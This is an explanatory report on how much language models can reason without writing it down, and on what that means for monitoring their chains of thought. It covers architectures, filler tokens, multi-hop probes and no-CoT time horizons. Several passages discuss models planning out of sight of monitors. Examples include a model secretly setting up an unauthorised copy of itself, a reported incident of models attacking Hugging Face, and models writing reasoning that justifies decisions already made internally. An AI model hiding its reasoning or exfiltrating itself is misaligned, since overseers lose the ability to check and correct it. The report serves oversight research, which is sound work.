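A model can also do this while writing normal text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) feed both the chosen token and the numbers from the last layer back into the model. These numbers can carry much more information than the token. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, a token can carry at most 18 bits, because the vocabulary has 262,144 entries. The last layer produces 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much.

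The full-bandwidth design lets a chain of computation run through every pass without going through the text. The total chain is no longer than in a standard transformer, because writing 1,000 tokens still takes 1,000 passes. One-billion-parameter models with this design matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. The design added under 1% to the computation per token.

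These models may use far less than the full length of the chain. Training them on long sequences of feedback would be slow, so most of their training had no feedback, and the rest used only one or two feedback steps in a row. The feedback stayed stable over far longer sequences, but that doesn't show that the models had learned to reason over hundreds of unwritten steps. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes another version, in which each layer can draw on the previous token's results from that same layer and every layer above it.

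Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no limit in terms of L, T and D for a model that stores its internal numbers in a permanent memory and reads them back in later sessions, because each session could continue the chain where the last one stopped.

### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

Text diffusion models work on many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps. After each step, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it gives a high probability.

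Engels and colleagues calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth with and without assuming that the blends are readable. If they aren't readable, the chain runs through all 48 steps and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the higher ratio to between 7 and 10.

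The researchers then tested whether the blends were readable. They removed the information about all tokens with a probability below 3%, and the model did just as well on maths, science and programming benchmarks. More than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, so the blends mostly contained guesses about what the text would say.

The final text can still leave out a step that mattered. In one test, the model had to continue a number series in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it, so the 3 didn't appear in the finished series.

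DiffusionGemma can also change an answer after writing the reasoning that comes below it. It was asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told to put the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step it had settled on 9, but it then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. (Both are defensible, depending on whether 400, which is a square, is counted.) A standard model would have had to commit to an answer before writing any reasoning.

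In monitoring tests, another model could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's responses as from Gemma 4's. But those responses spanned many canvases, and DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, like a standard model writing very long tokens. The tests therefore show little about how much it can work out unseen within a single canvas.

Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque serial depth, because its training didn't tie the blends to anything people can read. They doubt that tools for interpreting internal numbers can fully replace readable text and expect such tools to work less well on larger models. Their position is compatible with that of Engels and colleagues, who have good evidence that this model mostly uses its blends for guesses about the text, but acknowledge that heavy training on difficult problems could teach a later model to use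 them differently.

### Running the same layers again

A developer can also lengthen the chain within a single pass by running the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This is called recurrent depth, or looping. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes it with a short formula:

h⁽ʳ⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, …, R

Here f is a block of L layers, h is the set of numbers it works on, and R is the number of loops. The token goes through R × L layers, but the model stores weights for only L layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a looped model that did much better on reasoning tasks when it ran more loops.

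Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that all run about 20 layers for each token. One has 20 separate layers, while another has two layers at the start, two in the middle that it runs eight times, and two at the end. The looped model has about 31% as many parameters and is easier to deepen later. Running its middle layers 64 times would take each token through 132 layers without adding any weights, though the model might not benefit if it hadn't been trained that way.

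Very large loop counts are slow because each loop has to wait for the one before it, so ten loops through a block take ten times as long as one. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) also finds that looping a block adds less than stacking the same number of separate copies. For a model of fixed size, the best number of loops grows roughly with training compute to the power of 0.24, so 100 times the compute calls for about three times as many loops. If this holds for the largest models, their developers have little reason to use hundreds of loops.

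*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes a parallel loop transformer, which produces each token faster by running several loops at the same time. It can do this because each loop passes its result to the next loop at the neighbouring token. The chain of unwritten computation should still be just as long, because it goes through every loop.

Even a strict limit on loops per token may not limit the chain of sequential computation. Attention normally reads earlier tokens' results only from lower layers. To save memory, a looped model can let the first loop at one token read what the last loop produced at an earlier token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the chain can then grow with every token, as it does in continuous latent reasoning. Developers who report a model's depth should therefore state whether the figure covers one token or a whole response. This matters for GPT-6 Astra,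 which reportedly loops its layers.

### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point in the computation is readable. One is to test whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and the other is to look at how training shaped it. A model that learned to produce tokens by imitating human writing will probably use them much as people do.

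Sheffield and colleagues turned the second idea into rules. A point counts as readable if pre-training taught the model to produce something people can understand there, such as text, code or images. The model can use only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with a clear function, such as marking the end of a text. Developers also mustn't alter the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. The table shows how the rules apply to several possible changes.

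| Change to a standard model | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Its written reasoning becomes garbled during training | None |
| It learns to do several written steps within one pass | None |
| It becomes a diffusion model that passes on only tokens | Little |
| It uses Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderate increase |
| It runs all its layers k times per token | Multiplied by k |
| It reasons in new tokens with no human meaning | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
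| It feeds back blends of tokens or internal numbers | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count a blend of tokens as readable if training hadn't changed what the tokens mean. Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because the model never saw such blends in pre-training.

The advantage of the newer rules is that a developer can apply them before training a model, using only its design and training plan. The first two rows of the table show the drawbacks. The rules count a chain of thought as readable even if nobody can follow it. And if a length penalty trains a model to do reasoning without writing it out, the model's opaque serial depth stays the same.

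### Why depth has grown slowly

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width, and S is the length of the context. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling its width would roughly quadruple the number of weights but raise the depth only to 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double both the number of weights and the depth.

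Developers have put much of their models' growth into width and extra experts. Across open-weight models, depth has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token). A model with 16 times as many active parameters is therefore only about twice as deep.

Sheffield and colleagues combine this with the trend in training compute, which grows fivefold each year. If active parameters grow with the square root of compute, depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. This is an extrapolation from models with published designs. None of the open-weight models that reason in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The depth of closed models is unknown, but the researchers would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure.

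Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, have much more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescales a small set of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, and each rescaling takes about 100 steps, which adds about 12,200 steps to its total depth. But each of these steps works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any significant reasoning. The researchers call counting these steps a flaw in their measure.

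Kimi K3 is harder to judge because its extra depth comes from its DeltaNet layers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. That judgement requires looking at the design, since the number alone doesn't show which kind of layer the depth comes from.

Such errors matter less when a developer changes the architecture completely. Overstating a model's depth by a factor of two or three could hide several years of ordinary growth, but it would not hide a switch to latent reasoning with 1,000 unwritten steps. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, proposes that companies publish how they identify architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning, using opaque serial depth as the basic measure. A company that wants to keep its design secret could report its model's depth as a multiple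 of a public model's depth.

### More ability at the same depth

A copy of Gemma 3 27B with random weights can't answer anything, but it has the same bound of 11,662 as the trained model. A newer model with the same design could likewise know more facts or make better use of each layer without being any deeper.

Learned shortcuts can save many steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. The formula n × (n + 1) / 2 takes three steps: 1,000 + 1 is 1,001, times 1,000 is 1,001,000, and half of that is 500,500. A model that has memorised the answer doesn't have to calculate at all. The number of steps in a person's solution is therefore a poor guide to the depth a model needs, and a model that learns better methods can answer harder questions directly without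 any new layers.

Extra parallel computation can also help. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled more facts after many repetitions of "Let me think." than with no reasoning. The repeated sentence is fixed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. If Gemini is a standard transformer, the filler barely changed the depth of its computation and helped by giving it more positions to compute over in parallel.

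A limit on depth does little to prevent bad decisions that take only a few sequential steps. If a model can score 1,024 possible replies in parallel, it can pick the highest-scoring one in ten more rounds of pairwise comparison, whether the score measures honesty or how well the reply would deceive the user. A long plan in which each step depends on the previous one is harder to fit into a single pass.

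Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most dangerous plans are of this kind, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company that developed it. They acknowledge that some harmful actions need little unwritten reasoning. They don't estimate how many steps a dangerous plan would take, so nobody can yet use a depth of 5,000 or 17,000 to show that a model can't form one unseen.

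## What can current models work out without writing anything down?

To find out how much a model can work out without writing, researchers have to make it answer directly and count how often it is right, because the depth of its network doesn't show this. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models this way, with 1,000 problems per task and ten solved examples in the prompt.

### Sums without working

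One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Another was to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The inner brackets equal 4 and 1, their difference is 3, and doubling that gives 6.

The researchers gave each problem in two versions. In one, the model answered immediately after the question. In the other, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no information about the problem, but they give the model about 200 more positions to compute over. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models.

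| Model | Nested sums | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
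| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they accessed every model through outside servers whose settings they couldn't control. They also had to discard replies in which the two GPT models wrote out their working, so GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores may be somewhat too high.

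It is safer to compare each model with itself than with other models. A score near 50% on 1,000 problems is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the gains of 9 to 11 points on nested sums for Gemini and the two Claude models are well beyond what chance would explain, but most of the changes for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 are not.

Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly but gets fewer than one in five nested sums right, even though the multiplication looks harder to a person because it takes sixteen single-digit products and a lot of addition. None of those products depends on another, so a network can compute them in parallel, while each operation in a nested sum needs the results of the ones inside its brackets. The product also has seven or eight digits, so the model usually needs several passes to write it and can read the earlier digits while it works out the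 later ones. These differences would explain the gap, though the models may simply have seen more multiplication than nested sums in training.

Filler also made Opus 4.5 better at following an instruction that depended on a property of an answer it hadn't yet written, and did not make its multiplication less accurate.

### How filler came to help

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report that two earlier commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with filler as without it. To find out whether the architecture was the cause, they trained a small transformer (34 million parameters) on a puzzle suited to filler. The model is given a list of two-digit entries and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in both columns, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the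 last three entries (1, 7 and 2) add up to 10, and so do the second digits (0, 3 and 7).

A list of four entries contains six pairs. Each filler dot can add up one pair, in parallel with the others, and the next layer can check whether a third entry completes it. The model solved the puzzle perfectly with the dots, but without them it fell behind as the lists grew longer, even after five times as many training steps.

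However, the model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions that went through the pairs in this way. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that the architecture didn't rule it out.

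Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without any such training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and also found that repeating the question can serve as filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on factual questions that take three steps.

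Brauer and colleagues then tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Each prompt included five solved examples, and any filler came between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
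| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The questions with linked equations gained most. In the example, the model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164. Every number comes from the prompt or from the calculation, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

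Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on questions like the Mozart one, while shuffled numbers or letters left accuracy about 10 points lower. As the filler got very long, it stopped helping and then reduced accuracy. The effect isn't universal among large models. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained 4 points on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words and showed it examples. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. Some of that gain may come from excluding the other 29% of attempts.

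### Does the filler do any work?

The obvious explanation is that more positions allow more computation, and the effect of moving the filler supports this. Repeating the word "pause" many times after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question raised the score only to 73.4%. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can't work on the question during filler that precedes it.

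The effect of filler depends on more than the amount of computation it adds, though. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and the digits of pi. At one filler length, all 17 improved the model's multiplication by an average of about 2 points when the prompt included ten solved examples, but 13 made it worse when there were no examples.

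They then examined the internals of Qwen3-235B while it counted the variables in short pieces of code. Animal names helped a lot as filler, while Fibonacci numbers helped little. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers worked almost as well as animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The early part of the filler therefore seems to matter most.

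In another experiment, they used activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another. They replaced the values at the Fibonacci numbers with those at the animal names, one layer at a time. Patching at layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 restored over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while patching from layer 70 upwards restored nothing. The researchers take this as evidence that the benefit arises in early layers. But patching at the lowest layers is nearly the same as swapping the words themselves, so success there was almost guaranteed. The decline at higher layers is more informative, because it suggests that by about layer 70 the position that produces the answer has probably already received the information it uses from the filler.

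The researchers found similar hints using probes, which they trained to pick the correct count from the average of the model's internal numbers across the filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler. So the internal numbers across the animal names contained extra information about the answer, although the model may not have used it.

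The result that is hardest to explain by extra computation came from an experiment that blocked attention. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7%, so computation on the question at those tokens can't explain the gain. A second set of runs, with a lower starting score, showed the same pattern. Adding tokens also shifts the answer's position and changes how the model divides its attention, and either effect may have produced the gain.

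In DeepSeek V3, the filler dots do seem to hold intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues used a logit lens, which converts the internal numbers partway through the network into words as if they came from the last layer. When the model added two atomic numbers, the first number was readable in the first few dots, the second in later dots, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

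To test whether the answer depends on this content, the researchers paired questions such as Mozart's age plus 93 and someone else's age plus 93. They replaced what the model had stored at the dots for one question with what it had stored for the other. The other question's answer typically moved from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and it came first in 13% of cases. With the linked equations, the swap changed the model's answer 35% of the time but produced the other question's answer only 6% of the time. The dots clearly matter, but the model can still read the original question, which probably limits the swap's effect.

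So filler can hold question-specific working in one model, and it can also help another model that is unable to use it for such working. The two teams used different models, tasks and numbers of examples, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three possible explanations for why models do better when they write more: the words, the internal states, and the extra serial computation. Wang cites filler as evidence for the third, but fixed filler doesn't quite fit there because it adds positions without adding sequential steps. DeepSeek V3's equations illustrate this. With dots as filler, the values 51, 102, 81 and so on would appear in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the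 model wrote it. It is less clear why extra positions help with a chain of dependent steps. Perhaps the model attempts the same step at several positions, which makes that step more reliable.

Training a model to use filler has proved difficult. Reinforcement learning on multiplication made Qwen3-235B much better at the task, but adding filler raised its score by only 0.4 points on 10,000 test problems, which is within chance. Fine-tuning it on filler written by Opus 4.5 didn't work either, as might be expected, since the numbers from 1 to 100 are the same whichever model writes them.

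### What a two-step question requires

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" in one pass, a model first has to get from spinning webs to spiders, and then from spiders to eight. The word "spider" isn't in the text, so the model has to pass the first result to the second step inside the network.

The model also has to find the intermediate answer in an early enough layer. Suppose a model has 60 layers and looks up facts about animals' bodies in layers 20 to 35. It can use those layers to find the number of legs if it has identified the spider by layer 15. If that happens only in layer 40, those layers have already run, and the model may fail even though both facts are stored in its weights. Writing the word "spider" down first would avoid the problem.

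There is good evidence that models fail in this way. Brauer and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied internal numbers from a later layer back to an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models retrieved the linking fact correctly but their higher layers often didn't use it.

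Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether models complete prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in two steps, first identifying Stevie Wonder and then using that to find his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

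A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that a model took both steps, because it may have seen the answer in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tried to rule this out. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the two facts correctly 8.4% of the time and GPT-4o 7.6%. The results varied widely with the type of fact linking the two steps. When it was a country, the two models scored 82.6% and 84.5%, and when it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. An overall score for two-step reasoning therefore depends heavily on which questions are in the test.

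Testing models on invented facts rules out memorised answers but can understate what the models can do. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models scored 0% when they had to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. They succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same documents, or when one of them came from the model's original training.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of Greenblatt's three-step questions correctly without any filler, so at least one recent model can sometimes manage a third step. This score isn't comparable with the 2024 scores, which come from different questions.

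Small models still struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt contained three people's birth years and three links of the form "born in the same year as", followed by a question about the birth year of someone at the other end of a link. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Changing the wording, the answer format or the type of question didn't help. The ability may need larger models, more training or both.

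### Intermediate results inside a single pass

Anthropic's experiment with Dallas, Texas and Austin showed that changing an unwritten step can change the answer. The company's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on newer models and many more questions. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word, the lens finds the pattern of internal numbers that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Researchers can use the patterns to see which words are active at a given layer, or swap one word's pattern for another's.

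For the sentence about webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use the first result to find the second, because swapping the intermediate step (the animal) worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer (the number). If the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", and swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

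The lens can also show the intermediate steps of arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the lens's top reading became 21 about 70% of the way through the network, 42 after roughly another 8% of the layers, and 49 only near the end. The three operations took up most of the last third of the network, which may help explain why the model correctly answered fewer than half of the problems with five to seven operations. This is only a rough guide, because the model might start earlier on a longer problem.

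When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest of these patterns at each token across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. On school maths problems, suppressing the patterns hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to have replaced the ones it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

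Some unwritten computation doesn't show up in the lens. Given a passage with lines of roughly equal length, the model continued it and broke the lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The lens also works best for concepts that a single token can express, and the patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so a step may have taken place even if the lens doesn't show it.

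### Answers that form before the reasoning does

Reasoning models can also reach an answer internally long before it appears in their written reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Theater*, using four-option multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They cut the reasoning off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from each in three ways. They used probes to read the model's internal activations, forced the model to answer immediately, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the text so far had settled on an option.

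On a corrected version of MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step. The model that read the text caught up much later. On the harder questions in GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out its answer as it wrote. For gpt-oss, the model that read the text still lagged somewhat.

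In 215 of 522 responses to the exam questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of R1's final answer from start to finish. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. But on a Python programming question, the probe at first favoured an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The probe's prediction changed when R1's reasoning turned to the newer version.

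Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative, a word that suggests a show for the reader. A more ordinary explanation, which they partly give themselves, is that R1's training did little to discourage length, so little pushed the model to stop once it had an answer. When the model wrote that it was reconsidering or had noticed something, the remark was usually meaningful. Such remarks were about twice as frequent, per step, in responses where the probe hadn't been confident throughout.

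Much of the text was unnecessary for getting the answer. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the exam questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of the later reasoning may only check an answer the model has already reached.

A model's choice among four letters is easier to predict than most of what models do, and a probe that detects the answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Probes could also read the answer earlier in larger models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe started near chance on the exam questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

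Decisions about actions can form early too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. In some cases, the probes predicted this correctly before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision. This reversed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in the reasoning it wrote afterwards.

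## How fast is the ability to answer without reasoning growing?

A test of direct answers stops measuring progress once models get nearly every question right, as GPT-5.5 did with nested sums. Tracking growth over several generations of models requires a scale that covers both easy and hard problems, and researchers usually use the time a person takes to solve them. OpenAI's models seem to have progressed, in nine months or less, to solving maths problems that take a person almost nine times as long, without writing out any reasoning. That figure comes from only two models, and people disagree about what caused the rise.

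### From test scores to minutes

The method comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to IEEE Spectrum, METR collected tasks of varying difficulty, recorded how long people took on average, and had language models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR let the models reason in writing at any length. A no-CoT time horizon is the same measure for direct answers.

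Models don't succeed at everything below some length and fail at everything above it, so researchers fit a curve. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, describes METR's as a logistic curve. With the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis, it can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Software picks the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever β is. Because of the logarithm, doubling t from 1 minute to 2 counts as much as doubling it from 30 to 60.

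The table shows two invented models with β = 1.

| Time a person takes | Model with a 4-minute horizon | Model with a 40-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 71% |
| 40 minutes | 9% | 50% |
| 64 minutes | 6% | 38% |

The second horizon is ten times the first, which is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). Three doublings of 4 minutes would give 32 minutes, and four would give 64.

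A model with a 40-minute horizon isn't necessarily reliable on problems that take people 40 minutes. The second model reaches 80% accuracy only on problems that take people 10 minutes or less. Witkin points out that METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons, though both have grown at a similar pace.

The estimate also becomes less reliable when the test is too easy for the model. If the longest problems in the example took 16 minutes, the second model would score above 70% at every length, and its 50% point would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR has had this problem with software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in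 the set.

The horizon measures how long a person takes, so a horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that a model does 30 minutes of human thinking between two tokens. Someone who spends half an hour on a competition problem may spend most of it on approaches that fail. A model that spots the right approach at once, or remembers the answer, needs far fewer steps.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work, partly because a program must be able to score them and mistakes have few consequences. The second problem is extreme in competition maths, because every question has one checkable answer. A no-CoT horizon on maths is therefore weak evidence about how long a plan a model could form without visible reasoning.

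### Half an hour of competition maths

The main measurement appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths without a chain of thought and estimated its time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. For scale, AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

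Astra's horizon is 8.6 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, which amounts to 3.1 doublings. OpenAI rounds this to "about an order of magnitude" and says the horizon "may" have risen by that much. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so it preceded Astra by at most nine months. That works out to one doubling every three months or faster. When METR first published its horizons for software tasks, they were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the same rise would have taken almost two years.

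OpenAI's own tests also suggest that this ability is growing. With the setting "reasoning=None", which prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. These included tasks where it could not reason in a tool call or the response instead, such as those that require a number immediately. OpenAI gives no scores for this result.

OpenAI had no plans to offer the setting to customers, so outside researchers have to ask Astra for an immediate answer in one of its ordinary modes and check that the record shows zero reasoning tokens. If the record shows zero for every question, they can keep all the answers.

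Withholding the setting doesn't remove the ability to answer without reasoning, though. Astra can still skip its reasoning when it is allowed to reason, and in OpenAI's tests it produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than Sol did.

Astra still needs written reasoning for many math problems. For a different experiment, OpenAI easily found problems of varying difficulty that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve.

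### Could Astra have memorised the problems?

The UK AI Security Institute warned that it had limited time for testing and that contamination may have inflated its estimate. Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Competition problems are especially prone to this because people post them online with full solutions. Contamination is a bigger worry for direct answers than for most tests because a memorised answer looks exactly like one the model worked out without visible reasoning.

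A little memorisation can make a model's horizon look much longer than it is. Suppose Astra's success follows the curve in the table, with β = 1, but it has also memorised the answers to 20% of the problems, spread evenly over all lengths. If its apparent horizon were 30.9 minutes, its true horizon would be about 19 minutes. If Sol had memorised none of the problems, Astra would have to have memorised about 44% of them for memorisation to explain the whole gap between the two models.

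That much inflation seems unlikely, but some seems plausible. Astra also answers some newly invented questions that chain several facts together, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

### Did looping cause the jump?

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model loops its layers, a technique also called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct a July incident in which several of OpenAI's models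 attacked Hugging Face.

Several of the experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, made this point to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

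Looping adds unwritten steps before each token, but the model can still use those tokens to write a chain of thought. Astra writes one, and OpenAI analyses it at length in its card. Kahn makes looping sound worse than it is by describing the final answer as a looped model's only readable output.

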